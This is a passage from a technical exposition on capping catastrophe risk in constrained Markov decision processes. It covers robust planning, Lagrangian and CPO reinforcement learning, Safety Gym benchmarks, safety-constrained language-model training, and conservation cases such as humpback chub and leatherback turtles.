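| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck. Requiring a 98% chance of return in the average model worked just as badly. Among the rovers with the full requirement, stricter levels reduced exploration, and a level of 100% prevented it.

The 98% doesn't apply to the whole journey, though. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as its new home, so the small risks it permits can add up over many steps.

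### Capping the risk in the worst model

Instead of relying on one estimated model, a planner can require the cap to hold in every model that the data leave plausible. A **robust constrained MDP** has a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set. In the version with a cap on risk, the planner solves

maximise the lowest V_P(π) over all P in 𝒫

subject to ξ_P(π) ≤ τ for every P in 𝒫

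where V_P and ξ_P are the reward and the risk if P is the true model. An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how this relates to confidence. If a procedure for building 𝒫 from data includes the true model 95% of the time, then the planner's worst-case reward guarantee holds at least 95% of the time. The same argument applies to the cap.

Robustness can greatly reduce reward. Suppose the data for the four-policy example are consistent with every action being 20% more likely to cause a catastrophe than estimated. B's worst-case risk is then 0.06 and C's is 0.048. Under a cap of 0.05, the planner can use B on only one step in six, with C on the others, and earns about 2.8. If the original estimates were correct, using B on every step would have met the cap and earned 7.

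*Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) gives each action a separate risk score, equal to its worst-case probability of leading directly to an error state. The planner removes any action that could push a run's total score above the cap, then finds the best policy with the remaining actions. Every resulting policy meets the cap, because the probability of failure can't exceed the highest total score of any run.

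However, the total charge can be much higher than the actual risk. In one of their examples, a policy faces a worst-case risk of 30% at each of two steps. Its true worst-case risk is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, because the process reaches the second step only 70% of the time. Its total charge is 60%, so under a cap of 55% the method rejects it and chooses a policy with less reward.

The method also does not benefit from randomising. In another example with a cap of 5%, it selects a policy that earns 0.30 without risk, although a mixture of this policy and a riskier one would earn 0.60 with a risk of 4.9%. Like Ho and colleagues' recursive constraints, the method may reject every policy if the charges can accumulate over any number of steps. Dimitrova and colleagues suggest treating states from which failure is certain as error states, which avoids this problem in some cases.

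More recent methods handle the worst-case limit on expected cost directly. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains why a multiplier may not work. The worst model depends on the policy, so mixtures of occupancy measures no longer behave as they do in an ordinary constrained MDP, and strong duality can fail even with randomised policies. The worst model for reward may also differ from the worst model for safety.

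Their algorithm avoids multipliers by switching between two aims. It reduces the policy's worst-case cost when that cost is above the limit, and otherwise it improves the reward. To guarantee that the final policy meets the limit, the planner has to know a margin by which the best policy stays below it. Otherwise, the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount that the planner chooses.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* is another 2025 method that does not rely on strong duality. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) searches for the best achievable reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible targets. On four small test problems, Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm took between 49 and 177 seconds, while the 2024 method took between 190 and 620. Both rely on a procedure that finds the worst model for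 a given policy. Finding that model is practical when the worst case for each state and action is independent of the others, but NP-hard in general.

Assuming independent worst cases makes the planner more cautious than the evidence requires. A wet year might help tamarisk in one segment of a river and native plants in another, but the planner would prepare for the worst weather in both at once. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because such analysis treats the environment as an adversary, and describes less conservative methods that consider only part of the uncertainty set.

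Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, show how much data a planner needs to build a suitable set of transition distributions. They limit the probability that a total discounted cost exceeds a budget. For each state and action, they collect n samples of the next state and keep every distribution close enough to the observed frequencies, including some that give positive probability to states that never appeared in the samples. Working backwards from the last step, they then calculate the probability of exceeding the budget, using the worst distribution in the set each time.

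Suppose there are 400 combinations of state and action, each with at most two possible next states, and the planner wants 95% confidence overall. After 299 samples of an action without a catastrophe, the set still includes catastrophe probabilities as high as about 4.8% for that action. Reducing this to 1% takes about 1,630 samples per combination, or about 650,000 in total. But the bounds hold for all policies at once, so the planner can choose a policy after seeing the data, and its bound remains valid even if the policy looked safe only by luck.

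Lu and Yi also prove that the number of samples has to grow with 1/ρ², where ρ is the gap between the cap and the risk of the policies used as the reward benchmark. Narrowing this gap from one percentage point to a tenth of a point therefore takes about a hundred times as much data for the safety check. If no policy passes the check, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED", because a feasible policy may still exist. The result assumes that the planner can solve the remaining optimisation problem, which may be intractable.

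None of these guarantees applies if the true model is outside the set. For example, the planner may assume that transition probabilities stay constant when a new plant disease has made extinction more likely. More samples from before the outbreak would only make the planner more confident in the wrong model. The list of catastrophic states can also be incomplete. In the tamarisk model, a herbicide that saved the native plants but killed every fish in the river would count as safe, because the model has no state for the fish.

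## Caps in reinforcement learning with neural networks

A walking robot measures dozens of joint angles and speeds, each of which can take any value within a range. It has too many possible states to list, so engineers can't solve the linear program for the cap. Instead, they train a neural network that takes the measurements as input and returns a probability for each action. A **policy-gradient** method runs the network in a simulator for a batch of episodes and estimates how a small change to each of the network's parameters affects the average reward. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise that average, and repeats.

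This procedure does not enforce a cap. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers developed most of the methods that do, and later work has mainly made them more stable.

### Raising and lowering the multiplier

**Primal-dual training** learns the multiplier λ alongside the policy. After each batch, it makes two updates:

θ ← θ + α × gradient of [ V − λξ ]

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(ξ − τ) )

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, α and η are step sizes, and V and ξ are the reward and risk estimated from the batch. The penalty λ rises while the policy's risk is above the cap τ and falls while it is below, so the engineer has to choose τ but not λ.

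Most software applies the same rule to an average cost and a cost limit. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* uses a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.035, so an average cost of 50 would raise λ by 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875. SafePO also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so that a large λ shifts weight from reward to safety without making the updates larger.

The four-policy example shows why the method oscillates. Suppose that the cap is 0.10 and η is 10, and that the learner finds the best policy for each λ exactly:

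| Round | λ | Best policy | Risk | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | A | 0.20 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 20.7 | B | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 20.2 | B | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 19.7 | A | 0.20 | +1.0 |

The cycle repeats forever. Over each cycle, the average risk is 0.10 and the average reward is 8, which is the best possible under this cap. But if training stops at round 4, the engineer is left with A, which has twice the permitted risk, because the guarantee covers only the average of the policies. To use the guarantee, the engineer would have to save every policy and pick one at random for each run. A smaller η shrinks the swings in λ, but the policy still switches between A and B because they tie at λ = 20.

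A neural network changes gradually, so it can settle on a mixture, but it may also overshoot. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that λ adds up past violations. It therefore keeps rising until the policy is back at the limit. By then it is too high, and the policy becomes too cautious. Adam Stooke and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020, borrowed from the PID controllers that engineers use to regulate machinery:

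λ = max( 0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost )

The proportional term falls as soon as the excess does, and the derivative term reacts before the cost reaches the limit. The engineer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D.

Vivek Borkar proved in 2005 that λ converges to the right value if the policy learns much faster than λ changes. Ding and colleagues (2023) added a regularising term to the Lagrangian so that the last policy converges too. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) points out that a method no longer matches its underlying theory once deep networks approximate its policies and values, so an engineer has to test the final network.

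### Limiting each update

Primal-dual training may break the limit many times before it settles. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to stay near the limit after every update. It relies on the **advantage** A(s, a), which is how much more reward action a brings in state s than the current policy's usual behaviour there. A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. Starting from the current policy π_k, CPO looks for a new policy π that solves

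maximise the average of A(s, a)

subject to J_C(π_k) + average of A_C(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

J_C is the expected discounted cost and d is its limit. The averages cover the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would choose there. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities change, so the last line limits the size of the step.

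CPO solves an approximate version of this problem, in which reward and cost change linearly with the parameters. The solution includes a penalty coefficient, which CPO calculates from scratch at each update. If no step of the permitted size meets the limit, CPO takes the step that should lower the cost fastest, without regard to reward.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) has to keep each update small because it predicts the new policy's risk using the states that the old policy visits. Suppose a robot enters a tunnel in 10% of runs and crashes in 10% of those, for an overall risk of 1%. An update then raises both the entry rate and the crash rate inside the tunnel to 20%. CPO adds one percentage point for entering more often and one for driving less carefully, so it predicts a risk of 3%. The true risk is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, because the robot also drives less carefully on the additional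 visits.

Achiam and colleagues proved that, if CPO solved the problem above exactly, the new policy would exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this equals about 1,400ε. If the only cost is a charge of 1 for a catastrophe, the bound is below 1 only when ε is below about 0.0007. It is therefore far too loose to support a cap of 5% in most problems, although the actual excess may be much smaller.

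### Lyapunov functions

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single limit on a whole run with a separate limit in each state. The engineer starts with a baseline policy that already meets the cap. A **Lyapunov function** L then assigns a risk budget to every state, with a budget of at most τ for the starting state. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state,

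L(s) ≥ immediate risk + expected L(s′)

so that the budget covers the risk of the next action plus the average budget of the states that may follow. Applying this inequality step after step shows that the total risk cannot exceed L(s₀), and therefore cannot exceed τ.

To construct L, the method spreads the unused part of the cap evenly over the baseline's expected steps. In the three-state process, suppose the baseline is C, with a risk of 0.04, and the cap is 0.05. The unused 0.01 is spread over two expected steps, which adds 0.005 to C's risk of 0.02 per step. The running state's budget is therefore 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. Since the process continues half the time, a new policy must satisfy

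0.05 ≥ immediate risk + 0.5 × 0.05

which allows an immediate risk of up to 0.025. Action B has exactly this risk, so the method can move from C to B in one update and raise the reward from 2 to 7. In a larger problem, the new policy would become the next baseline and the method would calculate fresh budgets.

If the calculations are exact, every policy along the way meets the cap. But the engineer must start with a safe baseline, and budget left unused in one state becomes available to other states only in the next round. A neural network also cannot compute L exactly. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) write that CPO and Lyapunov methods limit individual decisions more tightly than earlier methods did, but that these limits enforce the constraint poorly when the cost estimates are far off.

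### Letting the policy see the cost so far

**State augmentation** avoids some of this estimation by giving the network the cost incurred so far as an extra input. Anytime constraints require a similar running total.

In the published version of that work, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) also change the penalty so that it applies only to runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. Primal-dual training penalises cost in every run. They compare the two methods on a choice between three routes. Two routes give a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 3. The limit on the average cost is 4, and the policy has to choose each route at least 10% of the time.

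Under an ordinary multiplier, the cheap route becomes the favourite once 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. Under the new penalty, it does so once λ is above 1, because the cheap route incurs no penalty. Both methods then choose the cheap route 80% of the time and earn 4, at an average cost of 3.4. (The paper gives 3.8, but its own route costs imply 3.4.)

A policy that took the lower-cost route half the time would have an average reward of 5.5 and an average cost of exactly 4. Neither method singles out this policy, because the routes score equally at the switching point. The policy they choose exceeds a cost of 4 in a fifth of its runs, which a limit on average cost allows.

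The 2023 version also has a result about probability. For a limit c_max on a run's total cost, any penalty of at least

λ = (Ψ* − Ψ) / (α × c_max)

keeps the probability of exceeding c_max at or below α. Ψ* is the highest expected reward without any limit, and Ψ is the highest reward of a policy that never exceeds c_max. Such a policy has to exist. Add policy E, which has no risk and earns 1, to the four policies, and let a catastrophe cost 1, with c_max just below 1. For a cap of 5%, the formula gives a penalty of about (10 − 1)/0.05 = 180. The learner then chooses E, although B earns 7 and also meets the cap. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm reduces such excess caution by multiplying λ by 0.95 whenever no recent episode has exceeded the limit, down to a chosen minimum.

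State augmentation is useful for harm that accumulates, but the extra input doesn't help with a catastrophe that ends the run, because the cost so far is always zero while the policy still has decisions to make.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2021) gave the network λ as an input instead. In the four-policy example, the network could learn to play A when λ is below 20 and B when λ is above 20. If λ keeps changing after training, the cycle of A, B, B produces the right mixture. But λ responds only to measured violations, so this method suits an energy budget better than a limit on fatal crashes.

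### Safety Gym and the penalties that beat CPO

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) let researchers compare these methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) tested five algorithms on 18 such environments, with three training runs for each.

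PPO and TRPO are standard policy-gradient methods that restrict the size of each update. Here they did not take cost into account. The "Lagrangian" versions added a multiplier trained as described above. The results are relative to PPO, which scores 1 on every measure. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's average cost exceeded the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

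| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more reward than either Lagrangian method, but its policies far exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that exceeds the limit below any that meets it, so the Lagrangian methods ranked higher. CPO's poor performance surprised them.

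*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, cites this benchmark for the claim that penalty methods outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO. That description could mislead readers into thinking the penalties were fixed. The winning methods adjusted their penalties to meet a cost limit, so they were constrained algorithms too. The benchmark didn't test a fixed penalty, and Ray and colleagues argue against using one because an engineer can't check before training whether it is the right size.

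The benchmark shows that a simple multiplier can keep the average cost close to a limit on tasks where CPO fails to, but it loses most of the reward. This result doesn't refute the theory behind CPO, whose bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by a large amount. It also doesn't test Massiani and colleagues' theorem, which concerns fixed penalties in deterministic systems where zero risk is possible.

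### Newer comparisons

*GUARD* (2023) extended Safety Gym with more algorithms, robots and types of constraint. OmniSafe's *Case Study* also measures how widely costs fluctuate during training by recording the largest violation and how often the policy stays under the limit.

Spoor and colleagues ran one of the largest recent studies, with 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four tasks involve navigation and four involve moving fast without breaking a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and picked the best one for each of two cost limits. They then compared these best fixed multipliers with the standard update and a PID update, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each combination.

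Each method therefore faced 16 combinations of task and limit. Counting from the average costs in the paper gives these results:

| Method | Average cost above the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 7 of 16 | 27% |
| Standard update | 4 of 16 | 11% |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 175% |

The largest excess was on a navigation task, where the PID method had an average cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. Its reward there was 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the standard update, which met the limit. On another task with a limit of 25, PID met the limit and earned the highest reward. Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner, but they tested only one PID setting, with K_D at zero, so other settings might do better.

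Individual training runs can also exceed the limit even when their average is below it. On one task with a limit of 10, the standard update had an average cost of 9.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4 across the ten runs, so some of the trained policies probably exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

As of March 2026, PPO is still described as the most widely used algorithm for this kind of training. In the six years since Safety Gym, researchers have developed steadier variants of the Lagrange multiplier, but no method that reliably keeps a neural network under a limit.

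### What an average limit allows

Safety Gym charges 1 for every unsafe step and limits the expected total per episode. In episodes of 1,000 steps, very different policies can all meet a limit of 25:

| Unsafe steps | Average per episode | Episodes with any unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 100% |
| 500 in one episode in 20, otherwise none | 25 | 5% |
| 1 in every second episode | 0.5 | 50% |

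If touching a hazard meant hitting a pedestrian, the first policy would hit someone in every episode. The third policy's cost is one-fiftieth of the limit, but it would still hit someone in half of its episodes. If a collision ended the episode, the total cost could never exceed 1, so every policy would meet the limit.

*Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. A longer paper, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023), compares this with a limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode. By Markov's inequality, limiting the average to 0.05 guarantees that the probability of any unsafe step is at most 5%, but this is 500 times stricter than a limit of 25.

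Chen and colleagues proved that, compared with a direct cap, this stricter limit loses at most

λ̂ × δ × T / (T + 1)

in reward, where δ is the cap, T + 1 is the number of steps and λ̂ is the multiplier for the strict limit. They note that this is close to λ̂δ for long episodes, which makes the loss look small. But their multiplier applies to the *fraction* of safe steps, so it tends to grow with the length of the episode. If one more expected unsafe step would add m to the reward, λ̂ is m × (T + 1) and the bound is mδT. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, that is about 50m.

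### Following the gradient of a probability

To limit the probability directly, a policy-gradient method needs to know how it changes with the network's parameters. The probability that an episode is safe is the average of a number that is 1 for a safe episode and 0 otherwise, so the usual policy-gradient argument gives

∇P(safe) = E[ 1{safe} × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The update reinforces every action in an episode, but only if the episode was safe. The transition probabilities drop out of the formula because they don't depend on the parameters, so the learner needs only simulated runs. Combining the formula with a multiplier gives primal-dual training with a cap on the probability itself. The 2022 paper tested this approach on a navigation problem.

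An engineer can get the same result from existing software by using the yes/no memory described earlier, counting only the first unsafe step as a cost, and setting the limit to 0.05. The algorithms therefore don't require the limit on average cost that most benchmarks use.

The harder problem is that catastrophes are rare. Spoor and colleagues updated their policies every 20,000 steps, which is 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. If the risk per episode is 5%, about 36% of such batches contain no catastrophe, and at 0.1% this rises to about 98%. In a batch without a catastrophe, every episode has a weight of 1, so the estimated gradient is pure noise. The multiplier also falls after every such batch, even if the true risk is above the cap.

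Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced an actor-critic version, which reduces this noise by using a learned estimate. They proved that the algorithm is safe and near-optimal on average, so its guarantee has the same limitation as those of other primal-dual methods. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) avoids the gradient of the probability by replacing the cap with other constraints that guarantee it, and adds these to the objective as a penalty.

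When a robot hits an obstacle, a method by Marchesini and colleagues samples nearby states and calculates the fraction in which the network would choose the same dangerous action. It uses this fraction as a penalty, so the robot can learn about nearby dangers without experiencing each one. In simulated navigation and standard safety benchmarks, the method reached far fewer unsafe states than ordinary cost penalties or a Lagrangian method. But the fraction measures how the network behaves near known dangers, not the probability of a crash, so it can't replace a cap on that probability.

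### Constrained training of language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied primal-dual training to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They used human judgements to train two scoring networks, one for how helpful a response is and one for how harmful it is. The harm score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Ideally, every response would have a harm score of at most zero, but to make training practical, they limited the average harm score over prompts and responses and adjusted λ to enforce the limit.

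After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. But the constraint caps the average score, not that share. If 90% of responses score −1 and the harmful 10% score +9, the average is zero. A model can also offset harmful responses by lowering the scores of its harmless ones.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added a statistical test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train the model under a deliberately strict limit, then accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score is low enough. Their guarantee limits the chance of wrongly accepting a model whose average is too high, not the chance of a harmful response.

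*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, by Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), constrains individual responses. The method steers the model as it generates a response, without retraining it, and uses state augmentation to track how much of a safety budget the response has used. In theory, a large enough penalty keeps responses within the budget with probability close to 1. This guarantee depends on a network that scores safety, so a harmful response that the network scores as harmless counts as safe.

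A developer could cap the probability of harm by scoring each response as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and limiting the average score. The developer would still have to decide what the cap covers. A cap of 0.1% per response would allow about 1,000 harmful responses a day from a model that writes a million.

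## Caps on extinction and collapse in conservation planning

A conservation agency can usually estimate what it costs to protect a species, but not what it would lose if the species died out. Researchers have asked US households how much they would pay to protect threatened species, and *Safety in Numbers* (Donovan, Bair and colleagues, 2019) reports estimates from $6 to $95 per household. Each estimate values one change at one population size. But a hundred extra animals matter much more to a population of 500 than to one of 50,000, and almost nothing is known about how the value changes as a population shrinks, according to *Balancing conservation and commerce* (Donovan and Springborn, 2022).

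An agency needs this figure to use a penalty, but to use a cap it only has to choose an acceptable probability and a period. Donovan and Springborn think most wildlife managers would find that more comfortable. Extinction also suits a cap because it is permanent, so it can happen only once in a run.

### Official thresholds

The best-known official probabilities of extinction come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which sorts species by how threatened they are. Criterion E of the Red List uses the probability of extinction in the wild:

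| Category | Probability of extinction | Period | Equivalent constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | at least 50% | 10 years or three generations | 6.7% |
| Endangered | at least 20% | 20 years or five generations | 1.1% |
| Vulnerable | at least 10% | 100 years | 0.1% |

Where the table gives two periods, assessors use the longer one, up to 100 years. The last column applies to the period in years.

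These thresholds are for classifying species, not for choosing management actions. A species with a 9% extinction risk over 100 years is not Vulnerable under criterion E, but that risk may still be unacceptable, especially if a cheap measure could lower it to 1%. The species may also qualify as threatened under one of the four other criteria, which cover falling numbers, small ranges and small populations. A manager could decide to turn the last row into a cap by requiring a risk below 10% over 100 years, but the IUCN criteria don't require this.

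A biomass threshold constrains fisheries advice in the northeast Atlantic, where the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on catches. For many stocks, ICES scientists estimate a limit biomass, B_lim, which is the weight of spawning fish below which the stock is likely to produce fewer young. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) aims for the highest long-term catch while keeping long-lived stocks above B_lim "with at least 95% probability". This constraint caps the probability of falling below B_lim at 5%, and if the fishing rate with the highest catch would exceed the cap, ICES advises a lower rate.

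A stock that falls below B_lim can recover, so the cap has to specify how to count repeated falls. ICES's *Report of the Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE)* (2013) found three readings of the 5% limit in earlier evaluations. Suppose that the probability of being below B_lim is 2% in the first year, 9% in the second and 1% in the third:

| Reading | Result | Within 5%? |
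|---|---|---|
| Average of the yearly probabilities | 4% | yes |
| Highest yearly probability | 9% | no |
| Probability of being below B_lim at least once | 9% to 12% | no |

The last result depends on whether the bad years tend to occur in the same runs. Once the starting size of the stock no longer matters, the first two readings agree, but the third can remain far higher. If the probability is 5% every year and the years are independent, a stock has a 64% chance of falling below B_lim at least once in 20 years.

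Most of the 18 evaluations the workshop reviewed had used the average, which is the most lenient reading. ICES now states the limit for short-lived stocks, and for the ranges of fishing rates it gives the EU, as a probability of no more than 5% "in any single year". This matches the second reading and suits a stock that can rebuild.

### From a minimum population to a probability

Economists proposed limits like these before they had the mathematics to apply them. In 1952, Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup argued for a **safe minimum standard**, which keeps a renewable resource above the level where its decline becomes irreversible. Richard Bishop added in 1978 that society should follow the standard unless the cost is unacceptably high. A cap has no such exception, so a planner who wants an exception has to check the cost of meeting the cap and then decide whether to raise it.

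A safe minimum standard sets a floor for a population's size but doesn't include the probability of falling below it. When a population changes randomly, there may be no policy that can guarantee it stays above the floor. Ecologists estimate this probability with **population viability analysis**. They model births, deaths and bad years, simulate the population many times, and count how often it dies out or falls below a chosen size. The analysis can compare management plans, but it doesn't find the best one by itself.

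Donovan and colleagues describe several attempts to include the costs. In 1994, Claire Montgomery and co-authors calculated how much timber revenue the US would give up for each probability that the northern spotted owl survives. Robert Haight (1995) maximised timber revenue subject to a viability target for a species, using simulation to check whether the target was met and a penalty to enforce it.

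**Stochastic viability** theory starts from the constraints and may leave out reward altogether. Its main object is the set of starting states from which some policy can meet the constraints with a given probability. For a population that has to stay above a threshold y for T years with confidence Δ, this set is

{ s : some policy π gives P(Y_t > y for t = 1, …, T | s, π) ≥ Δ }

where Y_t is the population in year t. It extends the viability kernel from the section on large penalties, which required certainty. In the terms used here, the set contains every starting state from which a cap of τ = 1 − Δ is feasible. Donovan and colleagues looked for the cheapest policy that meets the cap from all these states.

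### Humpback chub in the Grand Canyon

The humpback chub is an endangered fish in the Colorado River. Rainbow trout, which people introduced to the river, eat young chub and compete with them for food. Crews can remove trout with electric fishing gear, but the area is remote and trips are expensive. Many local tribes consider the area sacred, and some object to the removals. The manager therefore wants to make as few trips as possible.

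Donovan and colleagues modelled the problem as follows:

| Part of the problem | In the model |
|---|---|
| State | number of adult trout and of chub, with 100 levels for each |
| Action | zero to six removal trips a year |
| Cost | $75,000 a trip, with a yearly discount factor of 0.97 |
| Collapse | 4,000 chub or fewer |
| Cap | 10% probability of collapse over the next 20 years |

The threshold of 4,000 applies only to the main river, and each young fish counts toward it as a fraction of an adult. This threshold corresponds to the managers' goal of 5,000 adults in the whole area. The model treats a collapse as permanent, although a real population of 4,000 chub might recover. This doesn't affect the cap, because only the first collapse counts toward it.

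If X is the number of trout, Y the number of chub and A the number of trips, the populations change each year by

X′ = 0.61 × 0.946^A × (X + new trout)

Y′ = 0.83 × Y + young chub × s(X)

Each trip thus removes about 5% of the trout, and six trips remove about 28%. The number of young chub varies at random between 400 and 3,500. The share of them that survives is

s(X) = [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(5 − 0.0009X))) ]¹²

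where the expression in square brackets is survival over one month. Yearly survival is about 92% without trout, 75% with 1,400 trout, 32% with 3,000 and only 2% with 4,500. If the number of trout stayed at 1,400, the chub population would average about 8,700. At 3,000 trout it would drift towards 3,600, which is below the threshold.

To find a policy, Donovan and colleagues used a tuned penalty:

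1. They guess a loss, Ω, that the manager incurs when the chub collapse.
2. They solve the resulting ordinary MDP.
3. They calculate the 20-year risk of collapse under that policy from every state.
4. They raise Ω if the risk is above 10% in any state from which six trips a year could keep it within 10%. Otherwise they lower Ω. They repeat this until they have the smallest Ω that works.

The result was $380 million, equivalent to losing about $11 million a year forever. Six trips cost $450,000 a year. The $380 million is the loss a manager would have to assume to choose this policy without a cap, not an estimate of what the chub are worth.

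With 1,400 trout in the river, the policy goes from no trips to the maximum of six as the chub population falls from 6,000 to 5,000. The policy usually keeps the chub population between 6,000 and 8,500. When the study appeared, the river had about 12,000 chub and 100 trout, and the policy was to do nothing.

One survey estimated that 1% more chub is worth $130 million to all US households together. The cap implies a value of $170 million at 4,000 chub, but $62,000 at 7,000 and $5,000 at 12,000. These implied values come from a version in which the manager expects to learn more about the trout. Someone who trusts the survey would therefore want much more protection than the cap requires when the population is well above the threshold.

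The method ensures that the policy meets the cap in the model, but a cheaper policy might also meet it. One reason is that the penalty covers collapses at any future date and discounts them by 3% a year, while the cap covers 20 years without discounting. Another is that some policies are not the best choice under any penalty, as the section on tuned penalties explains. Donovan and Springborn, who used the same method, acknowledge that no theory shows how close its policy is to the best one, although they expect the two to be similar.

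### What each further point of safety cost

Donovan and colleagues varied the required confidence from 50% to almost 100%. From a typical starting state, each extra percentage point added about $10,000 on average to the expected cost of removals. This is small compared with the total, which was $4.6 million in the version where the manager is unsure how much harm trout do.

However, $10,000 is the price of a stricter rule, which may lower the risk by less than one percentage point. The cap has to hold even in the most dangerous states where it is feasible, and a policy that meets it there is much safer in other states. Starting from 1,000 trout and 8,000 chub, for example, the 20-year risk is about 0.1%, so no rule could lower it by a full percentage point.

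The cost also rose and fell across confidence levels. If the starting state were fixed and every policy were allowed, a stricter cap could not lower the cost. Here, however, a stricter cap also has to hold in fewer states, so a smaller penalty may be enough if the most demanding state drops out.

Donovan and Springborn found much higher costs in the Pacific, where boats fishing for swordfish accidentally catch leatherback turtles. The state is the number of adult female turtles, and the action is the number of days that each boat fishes in a season. The cap is a 5% risk of extinction over the next 100 years, half the level at which IUCN criterion E would class a species as Vulnerable. The resulting policy depends strongly on the number of turtles:

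| Adult female turtles | Fishing days per boat | Expected turtles caught | Fleet profit for the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 1,500 | 11 | 70 | $27 million |
| 2,500 | 18 | 114 | $39 million |

The policy bans fishing below 957 turtles. The implied loss from extinction is $49 billion.

Starting from 1,200 turtles, raising the required confidence from 85% to 95% lowered the present value of expected profits by $32.6 million, or about $3.3 million per percentage point. The paper gives $3.6 million per point, which doesn't match its own total. But in the long run, average yearly profits were higher under the stricter cap, because a larger turtle population allows more fishing. The losses come in the early years, while the population is growing.

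The planner can also apply the cap to individual boats by charging them for each turtle they catch. At 1,500 turtles, losing one more adds $27,000 in extinction risk and $286,000 in lost future profits from tighter fishing limits, so the charge is about $313,000. Catching a single turtle could bankrupt a small operator, so Donovan and Springborn suggest that boats share the risk.

The results also show that a policy can satisfy a cap on extinction and still leave few turtles. Without accidental catches, the model predicts about 4,000 adult females. Under the policy, the population after 100 years averages about 800, which is below the level at which fishing may resume, so closures would be common. There is also a 19% chance that fewer than 538 turtles are left by then. From such a low number, even a complete ban can't keep the risk over the following century within 5%. Keeping turtles abundant,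 or the fishery open, would require a further constraint.

### Uncertain models and animals nobody can count

All these probabilities depend on a population model. For the chub, the most uncertain number is the 0.0009 in the survival formula, which represents the harm done by trout. With 2,000 trout, the formula predicts that 62% of young chub survive the year. If the true figure were zero, 92% would survive, and if it were twice as high, only 7% would. Underestimating the harm from trout therefore makes the survival prediction less accurate than overestimating it by the same amount.

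When Donovan and colleagues included this uncertainty, the manager started removing trout earlier, and the cap could be met from fewer states. They then assumed that research would make the estimate more precise after five years. This lowered the expected cost by 11%. About 80% of the saving came from better decisions after the research, and the rest from postponing some removals until the results arrived.

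In both versions, the manager plans with an average over the possible values. This has the same weakness as the average model of the rover's one-way gate, discussed in the section on unknown transition probabilities. If trout are more harmful than expected, they will be more harmful every year, so the risk could be well above 10% even though the average risk meets the cap.

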